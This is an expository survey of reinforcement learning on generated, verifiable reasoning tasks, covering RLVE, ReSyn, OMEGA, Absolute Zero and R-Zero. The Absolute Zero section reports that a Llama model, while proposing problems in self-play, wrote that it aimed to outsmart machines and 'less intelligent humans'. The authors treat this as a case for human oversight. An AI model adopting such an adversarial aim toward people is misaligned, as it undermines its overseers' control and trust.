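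That model was OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned to reason by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. After the same number of training steps, RLVE was about 2 points ahead of DeepMath-103K on average. An advantage in coding and logic is unsurprising, because DeepMath-103K contains only mathematics. But RLVE was also ahead on OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench and about level on AIME, without using any problems collected for those tests. This is better evidence of level 4 transfer than the ProRL comparison, because neither set of training problems was exhausted.

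All these outside tests used models with 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't show whether much larger models would benefit. Zeng and colleagues describe their approach as far cheaper than building DeepMath-103K, but they don't estimate the cost of their own labour. At half a day per environment, writing 400 would take one expert 200 working days.

### Environments written by a model

*ReSyn*, published in February 2026, replaces most of that labour with a language model. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon Web Services gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 topics, such as interval scheduling and graph colouring. For each one, Claude wrote eight environments in Python. One of them produces grids like this:

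```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

The solver has to find the path with the lowest total from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. Always stepping onto the smaller number gives 25. Going down the left side and along the bottom gives 24, which is the correct answer. The verifier calculates this answer with a short program.

Zeng and colleagues found that models asked to write environments struggled to design tasks that are easier to check than to solve. The *ReSyn* pipeline therefore filters what Claude writes. Claude reviews the code and requires each task either to have a verifier that needs no stored answer or to be much easier to solve with a program than by hand. It also looks for unclear questions and loopholes, and revises environments that fail. Claude then attempts the problems, and the researchers discard environments that don't get harder as the level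 rises. The filtering left 418 of roughly 800 environments.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 problems from these environments. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, rose from 65.9% to 75.2%, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 9.8% to 14.0%. Before this training, the model scored 70.4% on BBH when the prompt included three worked examples. The trained model scored 4.8 points higher than that without any examples, so it passes the test that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu proposed, but this margin is smaller than the 9.3-point gain when neither score uses examples.

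Some of the remaining gain may come from formatting. When the researchers changed the prompt and accepted more answer formats, the untrained model's score with three examples rose from 62.7% to 70.4%. On BBEH, a harder version of BBH, the trained model scored 14.3%, barely above the 13.1% it would get by always giving each task's most common answer.

To test breadth, the researchers kept the total at about 16,000 problems and varied how many environments they came from:

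| Environments | Problems from each | BBH score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 640 | 71.2% |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9% |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2% |

The largest collection did best, but 100 environments did worse than 25, and 25 already gave more than half of the full gain. The choice of topics could explain the jump at 400, because a larger collection covers more of the subjects that BBH tests. The researchers found many of the topics by showing a model one problem from each BBH task. Their list includes Boolean evaluation, date calculation and Dyck words (strings of correctly matched brackets), all of which have counterparts in BBH.

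Another experiment compared three ways of getting the correct answer. Training with verifiers gave 75.2% on BBH, training on answers computed by model-written code gave 74.9%, and training on pseudo-labels, which are answers a model worked out itself, gave 68.8%. The advantage seems to come from running code, whether the code produces an answer or checks one. On BBEH, however, the three methods scored within 0.4 points of each other.

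### Faults in collections made by people

Hand-written environments can contain faults. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *REASONING CORE*, audited Reasoning Gym and SynLogic, a collection of logic tasks for reinforcement learning. They used language models to review the code and attempt the easiest problems, then checked the suspected faults themselves. They confirmed serious faults in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. One Reasoning Gym verifier gave full credit to any answer that wasn't blank.

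SynLogic's futoshiki generator shows how a planted solution can go wrong. In futoshiki, the solver fills a grid with numbers that must satisfy the "less than" and "greater than" signs between some cells. The generator makes a valid grid and stores it as the answer, then chooses each sign at random regardless of the numbers on either side, so each sign has a 50% chance of contradicting the stored answer. With the usual four signs, the stored answer satisfies all of them in only one of 16 puzzles on average.

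Sileo and colleagues were presenting a rival collection and had repeatedly corrected it before the comparison, so their fault counts don't show which library is better. But faults like these can undermine training without producing an error message. RLVE's moving window would give some warning, because an environment whose verifier rejects correct answers would probably stay at level 0. If the verifier accepts everything, the level would instead rise as fast as the counts allow.

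### Joining environments together

Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, get more variety from existing environments by feeding the output of one into another. Take three operations on whole numbers: doubling, adding 3 and reversing the digits. Starting from 5, they give 10, then 13, then 31. From this one chain, the method can make several kinds of problem:

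- In a sequential problem, the model gets the starting number and the operations in order, and gives every intermediate result. Its reward is the share of steps completed before the first mistake.
- In a sorting problem, it gets 5, 31 and the three operations in scrambled order, and has to put them in an order that turns 5 into 31.
- In a selection problem, the list also contains operations that don't belong, so the model has to leave some out.

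A fourth format puts several unrelated problems into one prompt. The answers are still known by construction, because a program can run the whole chain. For sorting and selection, the verifier runs the model's proposed order and accepts any order that reaches the target. But a fault in one environment spreads to every chain that includes it. To reduce this risk, Xiang and colleagues kept an environment only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve more than 95% of the problems sampled from it.

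That filter also means the individual steps are easy for a strong model, and much of the difficulty therefore comes from the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 12-step chain without a mistake only 54% of the time.

Xiang and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter models on the same 300 environments, either singly or joined into chains. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the average score on outside benchmarks rose from 48.2 to 48.8 with single environments and to 51.3 with chains. For Qwen3-14B, it rose from 58.8 to 60.1 and 61.1. They also varied the number of environments with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which started at 49.2:

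| Training problems | 50 environments | 300 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Single environments | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Chains | 50.8 | 51.9 |

In the top row, six times as many environments added only 0.2 points, which is some evidence against the view that breadth drives general reasoning. This doesn't contradict the result from Zeng and colleagues, who measured success on held-out environments rather than outside benchmarks. Breadth may help a great deal with new environments but much less with other tasks.

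Training on chains built from 50 environments worked slightly better than training on 300 single environments, which Xiang and colleagues present as a gain in efficiency. However, they matched the runs by the number of problems and training steps, counting each chain as one problem. Since a chain contains several problems and needs a longer response, the model trained on chains got more practice and probably used more computing time. A fairer comparison would have matched the total amount of text.

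The best chain length is also unclear. Sequential chains of two to six steps gave averages between 50.7 and 51.2, with the highest at five steps, but differences that small could be due to chance. The 4-billion-parameter model earned almost no reward on selection problems, so the researchers left them out of its training.

Large developers have taken part in this research. Four members of Alibaba's Qwen team worked on the chains, and Amazon Web Services contributed to *ReSyn*. Neither paper reports using its method to train a released model. Nvidia's ProRL recipe included logical reasoning problems in a broad mixture, so the model's results can't show how much those problems contributed.

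### Generated tasks before reinforcement learning

Generated problems can also enter training much earlier, while a model is still learning to predict text. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) mixed them with ordinary text. They designed their generators, released in March 2026, to produce more variety within each task. For example, a typical planning generator produces problems about rearranging blocks under the same rules, whereas theirs also generates new objects, actions and rules. Separate solvers, such as theorem provers and planning programs, check the answers.

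Lacombe and colleagues trained models on 500 million tokens of ordinary text plus different amounts of generated material. The models had fewer than 100 million parameters and could rarely answer reasoning questions correctly, so the researchers measured how much probability they gave to the right answers. Adding generated material raised that probability with all three kinds of ordinary text, and the models also became slightly better at predicting the ordinary text. The best ratio was about one generated token for every two ordinary ones.

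The models given generated material also trained on more tokens in total. The extra training alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since adding as many generated tokens as ordinary ones worked less well than adding half as many. But no run added more ordinary text instead, so the study can't show that generated problems are a better use of the additional training.

The later study by Sileo and colleagues, published in August, avoids this difficulty by keeping the length of training fixed. They fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, on a mixture of web text and instruction data. In some runs, generated problems replaced 20% of the tokens. These are average scores over five runs:

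| Training data | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH (algorithmic tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| With Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
| With Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| With SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 |

Reasoning Core improved every score, but only the gain on DROP was large. DROP consists of questions about a passage, often ones that require counting or arithmetic, and scores answers by their overlap with a short reference answer. Reasoning Core trains the model to give short answers, so part of the gain may come from answering in the expected style. That habit helps less on LogiQA and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice tests, and the gains there were a point or less. Style can't explain the whole gain on DROP, though, because a fourth collection that also trains the model on short answers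 lowered the DROP score to 31.3.

Training on only the most promising tasks didn't work well. Sileo and colleagues picked the 50 Reasoning Gym tasks that had helped most on a separate part of BBH and trained on those alone. The model improved on LogiQA but did worse on most other tests than with the full collection. This modestly supports training on a broad set of tasks, since a task that looks useless on one test may help on another.

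They also tried training the model on full solutions. For problems about finding a route through a network, these listed every step of a standard search algorithm. Models trained on these long but correct solutions consistently did worse than models trained on the answer alone, even when the researchers shortened the solutions or matched the amount of training. A program's method may involve bookkeeping that is easy for a computer but doesn't help a language model much. So in this kind of supervised training, a generator's answers may be more useful than its worked solutions.

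After brief training on each Reasoning Gym task separately, a 360-million-parameter model had nearly mastered 6 of 95 tasks and made almost no progress on 45. Training on tasks where models ended with middling scores tended to improve their results on outside tests more than training on tasks they had mastered. The estimated difference was about half a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.94. This could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the idea behind RLVE's moving window.

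## OMEGA: generators built to measure how far learning reaches

Zeng and colleagues tested their models on held-out environments, but they didn't separate the ones that closely resembled a training environment from the rest. OMEGA, a set of mathematics problem generators released in 2025, pairs each training set with a test set that differs from it in one chosen way. Reinforcement learning helped a lot with harder versions of a practised problem, a little with problems that combine two practised skills, and hardly at all with problems that need a different method. Later experiments on other generated tasks got much better results on combined skills, mainly because the training conditions were different.

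### Three kinds of new problem

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 templated generators in six areas of mathematics, from arithmetic to geometry. Each template requires one solution method and has a measure of complexity, such as matrix size. Programs compute the answers, so this is forward generation, though some programs are less dependable than a sorting routine. One counts the crossings of two curves by searching a grid, which could miss two crossings that are very close together.

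The three kinds of test follow a classification of creativity by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Exploratory generalisation means solving harder problems of a practised type, which is level 2 transfer as defined earlier. For example, the model practises counting the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon. It is then tested on the same problem with a twelve-sided polygon.

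Compositional generalisation means combining two skills that the model has practised separately. In one pair, it practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, such as 21385 and 2961, and also finding the real roots of polynomials. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1 = (x^2+1)(x^3-1), \qquad x^4-3x^2-4 = (x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is $x^2+1$.

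Transformative generalisation means giving up the practised method for another. One training problem is to count the different five-letter strings that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The letter c must appear once, twice or three times, and those cases give 30, 60 and 40 strings, or 130 in total. The test problem is to count the strings of length $n$ that can be made from three letters, each available $n-1$ times. Going through the cases takes longer as $n$ grows, but a faster method is to start with the $3^n$ strings possible without the limits. The limits rule out only the three strings that repeat a single letter throughout, so the answer is $3^n-3$.

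### What the training changed

Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B followed the same pattern.

In the exploratory experiments, the model trained on complexity levels 1 and 2. On zebra puzzles, it started at 30% and gained 61 points on new puzzles at those levels and 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, it gained 31 points at the training levels and 8 points on harder problems. On divisor problems, training on levels 1 and 2 raised the level 3 score from 6% to 10%, but training on levels 1 to 4 left the level 5 score unchanged at 3%.

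Arithmetic errors don't fully explain such limits. The researchers found that in wrong answers to matrix problems, DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, spent about 65% of its reasoning on calculation at the lowest level but under 40% at level 7. Guesses made up much of the difference, although its calculations were more accurate at higher levels.

In the compositional experiments, scores on the separate skills often passed 69%, while most scores on the combined problems rose by 6 points or less. The pairing of common divisors with polynomial roots didn't improve. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a related one.

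These tests sometimes require more than combining two skills. In the polynomial example, the common factor $x^2+1$ has no real roots, so a model that found every real root of both polynomials would miss it. Some of the separate skills also remained weak. Accuracy on pattern matching rose only from 6% to 22%, so the model would usually fail any combined problem that depends on it, however well it combined skills.

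In the transformative experiments, scores on the new problems mostly stayed near zero. One score rose by 10 points, but the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on some variants. In the matrix-rank experiment, training raised accuracy on the practised problems by 56 points, but accuracy on the problems that needed another approach fell from 70% to 40%.

A model can easily learn this habit from a single generator. If one method solves every training problem, the model gets full reward for always using it and no extra reward for checking whether it fits. Lample and Charton's backward-trained model had a similar problem, having learned from its generator that integration makes expressions shorter. A model with such a habit can still make large exploratory gains, because the familiar method still works on harder instances.

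The scores near zero are weaker evidence, because many of the test problems are also much harder. In one experiment, the model practises on polynomials with rational roots and then has to solve $x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0$. Substituting $x=t-2/t$ turns this into

$$t^5-\frac{32}{t^5}=4$$

This is a quadratic in $t^5$ (the published hint mistakenly has $t^2$), and it gives $x=2^{3/5}-2^{2/5}$. Few people who can factor a cubic would think of that substitution. Sun, Hu and colleagues report no run that trained the model on the new methods, so a low score could mean that the model failed to switch to the new method or that it couldn't have carried it out anyway.

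### Practising combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that the models in OMEGA failed to combine skills because their training didn't reward it. To test this, they wrote 25 functions that alter a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbours, turning "aabb" into "ab", and func_15 puts marks around each letter, turning "ab" into "«a»«b»". A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies a second function to the output of the first, and so on. Running the code gives the answer to each problem.

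The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions. The model wrote solutions with the definitions provided, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. They then used reinforcement learning with the definitions still hidden, rewarding only the correct final string. The training problems used one group of functions, and the test problems used the others.

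Reinforcement learning on single functions brought Level 1 accuracy to about 90%, but Level 2 stayed below 25% and higher levels stayed near zero. Training on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs improved Level 3 accuracy by less than 1%.

The trained model still had plenty of room for improvement. A model that got each function right 90% of the time, independently, would solve 73% of Level 3 problems. Over half of the trained model's remaining failures came from mispredicting a single function, whereas before training it had often ignored or misunderstood how the functions fitted together.

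The skill also transferred to a held-out generator, Countdown, which looks little like the string tasks. In Countdown, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). After practising pairs of string functions, a model that already had the basic Countdown skills solved 35% of Level 3 problems without having trained on any combined Countdown problems.

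These results agree with OMEGA's where the two designs overlap. In both, practising skills separately didn't teach the model to combine them. Yuan and colleagues succeeded by training on pairs, and moving from pairs to triples resembles OMEGA's exploratory test more than its compositional one. Their problems also state which functions to apply and in what order, whereas in OMEGA the solver must work this out.

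Joining existing problems together gave a similar result. In *Composition-RL* (2026), the model has to solve one problem and use its answer in the next. Models trained on joined pairs did better on unseen chains of three than models trained on single problems, scoring 69.4% compared with 40.3% at 4 billion parameters and 78.4% compared with 58.5% at 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that practising only the individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

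Some combinations are harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the structure of a model's Countdown solutions during reinforcement learning. The model learned to solve larger puzzles and to use structures it hadn't trained on. It mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) first, but continued to struggle with ones such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)), where most of the operations are on the right-hand side. A model writes from left to right, so it may have trouble choosing the first number before it has worked out the rest.

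### Sudden success on unsolved problems

Several of OMEGA's creators also worked on *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with programming tasks. It adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The solver builds a factory from parts that read and remove colours from the front of the tape or add them to the back. In one family of problems, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented a text language for the factories, so models couldn't have seen solutions written in it.

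Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each, so rewarding only factories that passed every test taught it nothing. The researchers first rewarded the share of tests that each factory passed. That reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of factories passing every test. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. Accuracy barely changed for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%, a pattern known as grokking.

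The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain the delay. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, only about half of the steps contain a success. But GRPO gives rare successes a large advantage, and each improvement makes successes more frequent, so the curve looks flat for a long time before it becomes steep.

The recipe failed on a harder family of factory problems, where the model earned slightly more partial credit but never built a factory that passed every test. Training on a related family can replace partial credit, but only if the two families are alike in the right way. Training on another pattern-matching family led to success on the sequence problems, while training on an equally difficult family about reading tape as numbers did not.

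The model was tested on new sequence problems from the same family it had trained on. Its sudden success therefore shows that a model can learn to do something it almost never did before, but this is only level 1 transfer. To see how far such learning reaches, Sun, Cao and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons, using a physics engine to supply the correct positions. The 6,000 basic training problems came from six families, each with one complication, such as gravity or a rotating container.

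After 300 steps, accuracy was 70% to 85% on new basic problems, 15% to 50% at medium difficulty and below 10% on hard ones. On combinations that the model had never practised, such as a moving container with gravity, accuracy rose from near zero to 60% to 70%. It stayed near zero on problems with special starting conditions, such as a ball that bounces straight up and down forever. The researchers classify these problems as transformative, but a correct simulator would handle them without any new idea. The failures may instead come from programs that mishandle special cases.

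### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differed in several ways that affect what a model can learn:

| Experiment | Skills before reinforcement learning | Training problems | Reward | Result on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMEGA | Often weak | Separate skills | Correct answer | Mostly gains of 6 points or less |
| String functions | Taught beforehand | Pairs of functions | Correct final string | About 30% on triples |
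| Manufactoria | No success in 128 attempts | One family | Partial credit, then all tests passed | Not tested |
| Bouncing balls | Occasional success on basic problems | Separate complications | All tests passed | 60% to 70% |

The model learned to combine complications in the bouncing-ball problems without practising any combinations, so rewarding combinations isn't the whole explanation. Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute this success to the nature of programming. A program for a moving container and a program for gravity share most of their code, and adding the second effect can take a few lines. OMEGA's combined problems, by contrast, often need an idea that isn't part of either skill.

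Partial credit matters mainly when a model has no successes to learn from. Yuan and colleagues didn't need it because their model already knew the functions and could sometimes solve a pair. A low score after a short run is weak evidence of a permanent limit, since the Manufactoria run would have looked like a failure if it had stopped 400 steps after the reward changed.

Longer training alone probably wouldn't fix OMEGA's transformative results. The old method already solves all the training problems, so more training on them doesn't favor a different method.

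### Choosing among known methods

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested directly whether reinforcement learning can supply a missing method. Their problems use arithmetic that wraps round from 10 to 0, with scrambled names for the numbers. Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result. Others give the operations and the result and ask for the starting number. Suppose adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3. Working backward, 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 − 3 wraps round to 10. Working forward suits the first type of problem and working backward suits the second, though either method can solve both.

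The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture. All three copies solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward copy at about 50%, because neither improved on the type of problem that didn't suit its method. The copy trained on both learned to match the method to the problem and reached at least 95%. None of the copies developed a new method.

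Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small transformer from scratch on chains of simple symbol replacements, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model began to merge several replacements into one valid step, and it solved problems that it had rarely solved before the reward training, even when given many more attempts. In a similar experiment with logic circuits, Qwen3-4B found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training.

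The two findings are compatible. The new procedures were shortcuts built from steps the model already knew, and they appeared only when earlier training had organised those steps suitably. The forward-only model had no comparable way to learn backward reasoning.

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues offered a broader explanation for the conflicting results, including the dispute over pass@k, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Training often raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, its pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

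Their explanation treats each solution as a choice of method followed by its execution. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model's probabilities of choosing each method for a new problem, $S$ the methods that similar training problems favour most, and $M$ the methods that work on the new problem. Under simplifying assumptions, the probability of choosing a working method after training is

$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

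Suppose a model uses method A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and training favours A and B equally. Their probabilities rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, while C drops to zero. Training then helps on a new problem that only A solves, but if only C works, the model loses an ability it had, and no number of attempts restores it. If training instead favours a rare method that works, the model can solve problems that it almost never solved before. OMEGA's matrix-rank result is consistent with training having removed the method the problem needed, though nobody has tested whether this was the cause.

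The models' own solutions give mixed evidence on whether training produces new methods. Across 240 questions, training reduced the average number of different methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's responses used a method that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. Those methods weren't necessarily new, because a method that the model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. The theory can't show whether training produces new methods either, since it assumes a fixed list of methods from the start.

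### Choosing what to practise

If transfer depends on which methods a subject rewards, some subjects should transfer better than others. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, measured this across mathematics, programming, logic, simulation, tables and science. Training on 1,000 problems about tables raised accuracy on simulation by 14.6 points, while the same amount of mathematics raised it by 5.0. Mathematics, the usual choice for this kind of training, was among the subjects that helped the others least. Training on a random mixture of all six beat training on any single subject.

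Yang and colleagues then chose subjects automatically during training. Their method considers whether a model can learn from a problem, as RLVE's moving window does, but also estimates whether practising one subject will help with the others. Each training step changes the model's parameters in some direction. If two subjects change them in similar directions, progress on one should bring progress on the other, at least over small steps. The method favours subjects whose directions agree with the rest and updates its estimates as the model changes.

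With Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-3B, this improved average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over a version that considered only learnability, and added less than 1% to training time. The gain is modest, but it supports the view that transfer depends on the pair of tasks and on the model, so a single figure can't describe how far reinforcement learning generalizes.

Cheng et al. and Yang et al. trained mainly on existing problem sets, where researchers can't easily control which methods work on each problem. Generators like OMEGA's would allow a stricter test of the proposed explanation. A researcher could train one model on problems that a single method solves and another on a mixture where switching between methods helps, then compare them on the same transformative problems.

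## Absolute Zero: a model proposes tasks and a code interpreter supplies the answers

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model in training choose its own problems, whereas researchers chose every kind of problem that the OMEGA models practised. The model writes short Python programs, and a code interpreter runs each one to get the answer to a problem about it. This training raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score in mathematics from 23.9% to 39.1%, although nobody gave it mathematics problems to train on. Related systems take their answers from majority votes or documents, which lets them cover more subjects but makes the answers less reliable. This kind of training, known as self-play, often stops working after a few rounds.

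### One program, three problems

The same model plays two roles. As the proposer it creates problems, and as the solver it attempts them. Each problem starts from a triplet: a program, an input, and the output that Python returns. The program from the first section, which reverses a word and keeps every second letter, looks like this:

```
def f(word):
    return word[::-1][::2]
```

For the input "planet", Python returns "tnl". Hiding different parts of the triplet gives three kinds of problem:

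- To predict the output (deduction), the solver gets the program and "planet" and has to answer "tnl".
- To find an input (abduction), it gets the program and "tnl". The made-up word "lonet" also produces "tnl", so the verifier runs the program on the solver's input and accepts anything that gives the right output.
- To infer the program (induction), it gets examples of inputs and outputs. The proposer writes ten inputs, such as "garden" and "music", and a short message about the program. Python computes the outputs, here "nda" and "csm". The solver sees the message and five of the pairs, and its program must also be right on the other five.

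The hidden pairs prevent the solver from just listing the examples it has seen. They can also expose a wrong program that fits every visible example. If all five visible words had an odd number of letters, a program that dropped every second letter first and then reversed the rest would fit them all, but it would return "eap" for "planet". The message should help the solver choose between such programs, but nothing checks that it is accurate.

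Predicting a program's output is forward generation. Finding an input that produces a given output is backward construction, because the proposer chose an input before the output existed. Abadi and colleagues built their hardest problems the same way, by applying a one-way function to a secret input. A proposer could therefore create a practically unsolvable problem by calling a cryptographic function. The system bans Python's hashing modules, along with those for random numbers, dates and operating system access.

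The interpreter checks only the final answer. In one published example, the solver miscalculated several sums and concluded that the given outputs were probably wrong, but it still wrote the correct program.

### Checking and rewarding the proposals

Training begins with a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged. From there the model writes a starting stock of triplets. At each later step, the proposer sees six earlier triplets and an instruction to write something different. Every new program and input must pass these checks before joining the stock:

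1. Python runs the program on the input without an error, and the program returns something.
2. The program uses none of the banned modules.
3. A second run gives the same output.

Running a program twice can't prove that it always behaves the same way. A program that simulates a coin toss would give matching results half the time, so excluding such programs depends largely on the ban on random numbers.

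The solver then makes eight attempts at each problem to estimate its difficulty. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is zero when $\bar r$ is 0 or 1, and $1-\bar r$ otherwise:

| Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 |

The reward is highest, at 0.875, when exactly one attempt in eight succeeds, and it drops to nothing when none do. Aiming for very hard problems is therefore risky. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$, the proposer's average reward is

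$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

where the second term accounts for the times when all eight attempts fail. This is largest when $p$ is about 26%, so the proposer does best with problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. An invalid proposal costs it a point.

Training updates both roles together. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, but Absolute Zero compares each response with others in the same role and on the same kind of problem. If it compared responses across different kinds of problem, even good attempts at a kind with low overall rewards would look bad.

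### Gains in code and mathematics

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, all from outside the system. This is level 4 transfer. The table shows average scores before and after self-play:

| Starting model | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% |
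| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0% → 55.2% | 27.5% → 38.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5% → 31.6% | 3.4% → 6.8% |

Averaged over the two subjects, the three coding models gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, from smallest to largest, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more. But the whole trend comes from mathematics, since the 14B model gained slightly less in code than the 3B model. The 14B model's mathematics score also started suspiciously low. On Minerva, one of the six benchmarks, it scored 10.7% before training, while the 3B model scored 18.4%. A model nearly five times as large is probably not worse at mathematics, so some of its gain may come from learning to present answers properly.

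Coding results were also mixed. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B fell from 78.0% to 70.7% on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, but improved by 13.5 points on the harder LiveCodeBench.

The 7B coding model averaged 50.4% over both subjects, compared with 48.6% for the best earlier model of its size, which was trained on 57,000 human-curated problems. That margin is small, given that each model had one attempt per problem and one more correct AIME answer adds 3.3 points to that year's score. Models trained on mathematics problems still did better in mathematics, where the best averaged 45.8%.

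The transfer from code to mathematics is more impressive. Zhao and colleagues report that six models trained on ordinary coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Four started from instruction-trained models, which had less to gain because they were already much better at mathematics. The other two started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, compared with 15.2 points from self-play.

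The study has no control run with a format-only or random reward, though such rewards can produce large gains in some Qwen models. All the self-play runs used a chat template, which Wu and colleagues found can sharply lower a base model's score. After self-play, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.8% over both subjects, while Alibaba's instruction-trained version, which had learned from over a million examples, averaged 46.7%. Matching that score without any outside problems is an achievement, but both kinds of training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already had.

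### How much the proposer contributes

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the system removed:

| Training | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 27.5% |
| Predicting outputs only | 54.6% | 32.0% |
| Predicting outputs and finding inputs | 54.2% | 33.3% |
| All three tasks, but the proposer sees no earlier triplets | 54.4% | 33.1% |
| All three tasks, but only the solver learns | 54.8% | 36.0% |
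| Full system | 55.2% | 38.4% |

Inferring programs seems to be the most useful task, since adding it raised the mathematics score by 5.1 points. It is also the task that requires the solver to find a general rule. No run left out only the input-finding task, so its separate contribution is less clear.

The model gained 10.9 points in mathematics, and 8.5 points without training the proposer. Most of the benefit therefore came from solving varied programs that the model could already write. Showing the proposer earlier triplets raised the score more than rewarding it for difficulty did.

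The difficulty reward also encourages programs that look harder than they are. When Zhao and colleagues compared the proposer's and solver's programs for the same functions, the proposer's were slightly more complicated on average. One published proposal is presented as rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list, but the program uses only the list's length, so any list of 20 items produces the published output. The solver has to work out the length, but much of the program is unnecessary. Running the code guarantees that the answer is correct, but not that solving the problem practises the skill it appears to need.

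The Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning. While proposing a problem at step 132, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and argue that such systems still need human oversight. They saw several similar passages but don't say how common these were. The proposer's instructions ask for a difficult problem and describe it as an IQ test, so the passage may be an exaggerated version of those instructions. These passages are a reason to monitor self-play, but they don't show that the model had formed a goal of its own.

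### Answers by majority vote

An interpreter can check only tasks that run as code. These include software repair, the subject of the next section, but not most questions written in words. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the interpreter with a vote among the solver's own answers.

R-Zero starts with two copies of a base model, one as proposer and one as solver. The proposer writes 8,000 mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and a question stays in the training set only if three to seven of the ten answers match it. The solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps before a new round begins.

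Let $\hat p$ be the share of answers that match the pseudo-label. Before a deduction for repetition, the proposer's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

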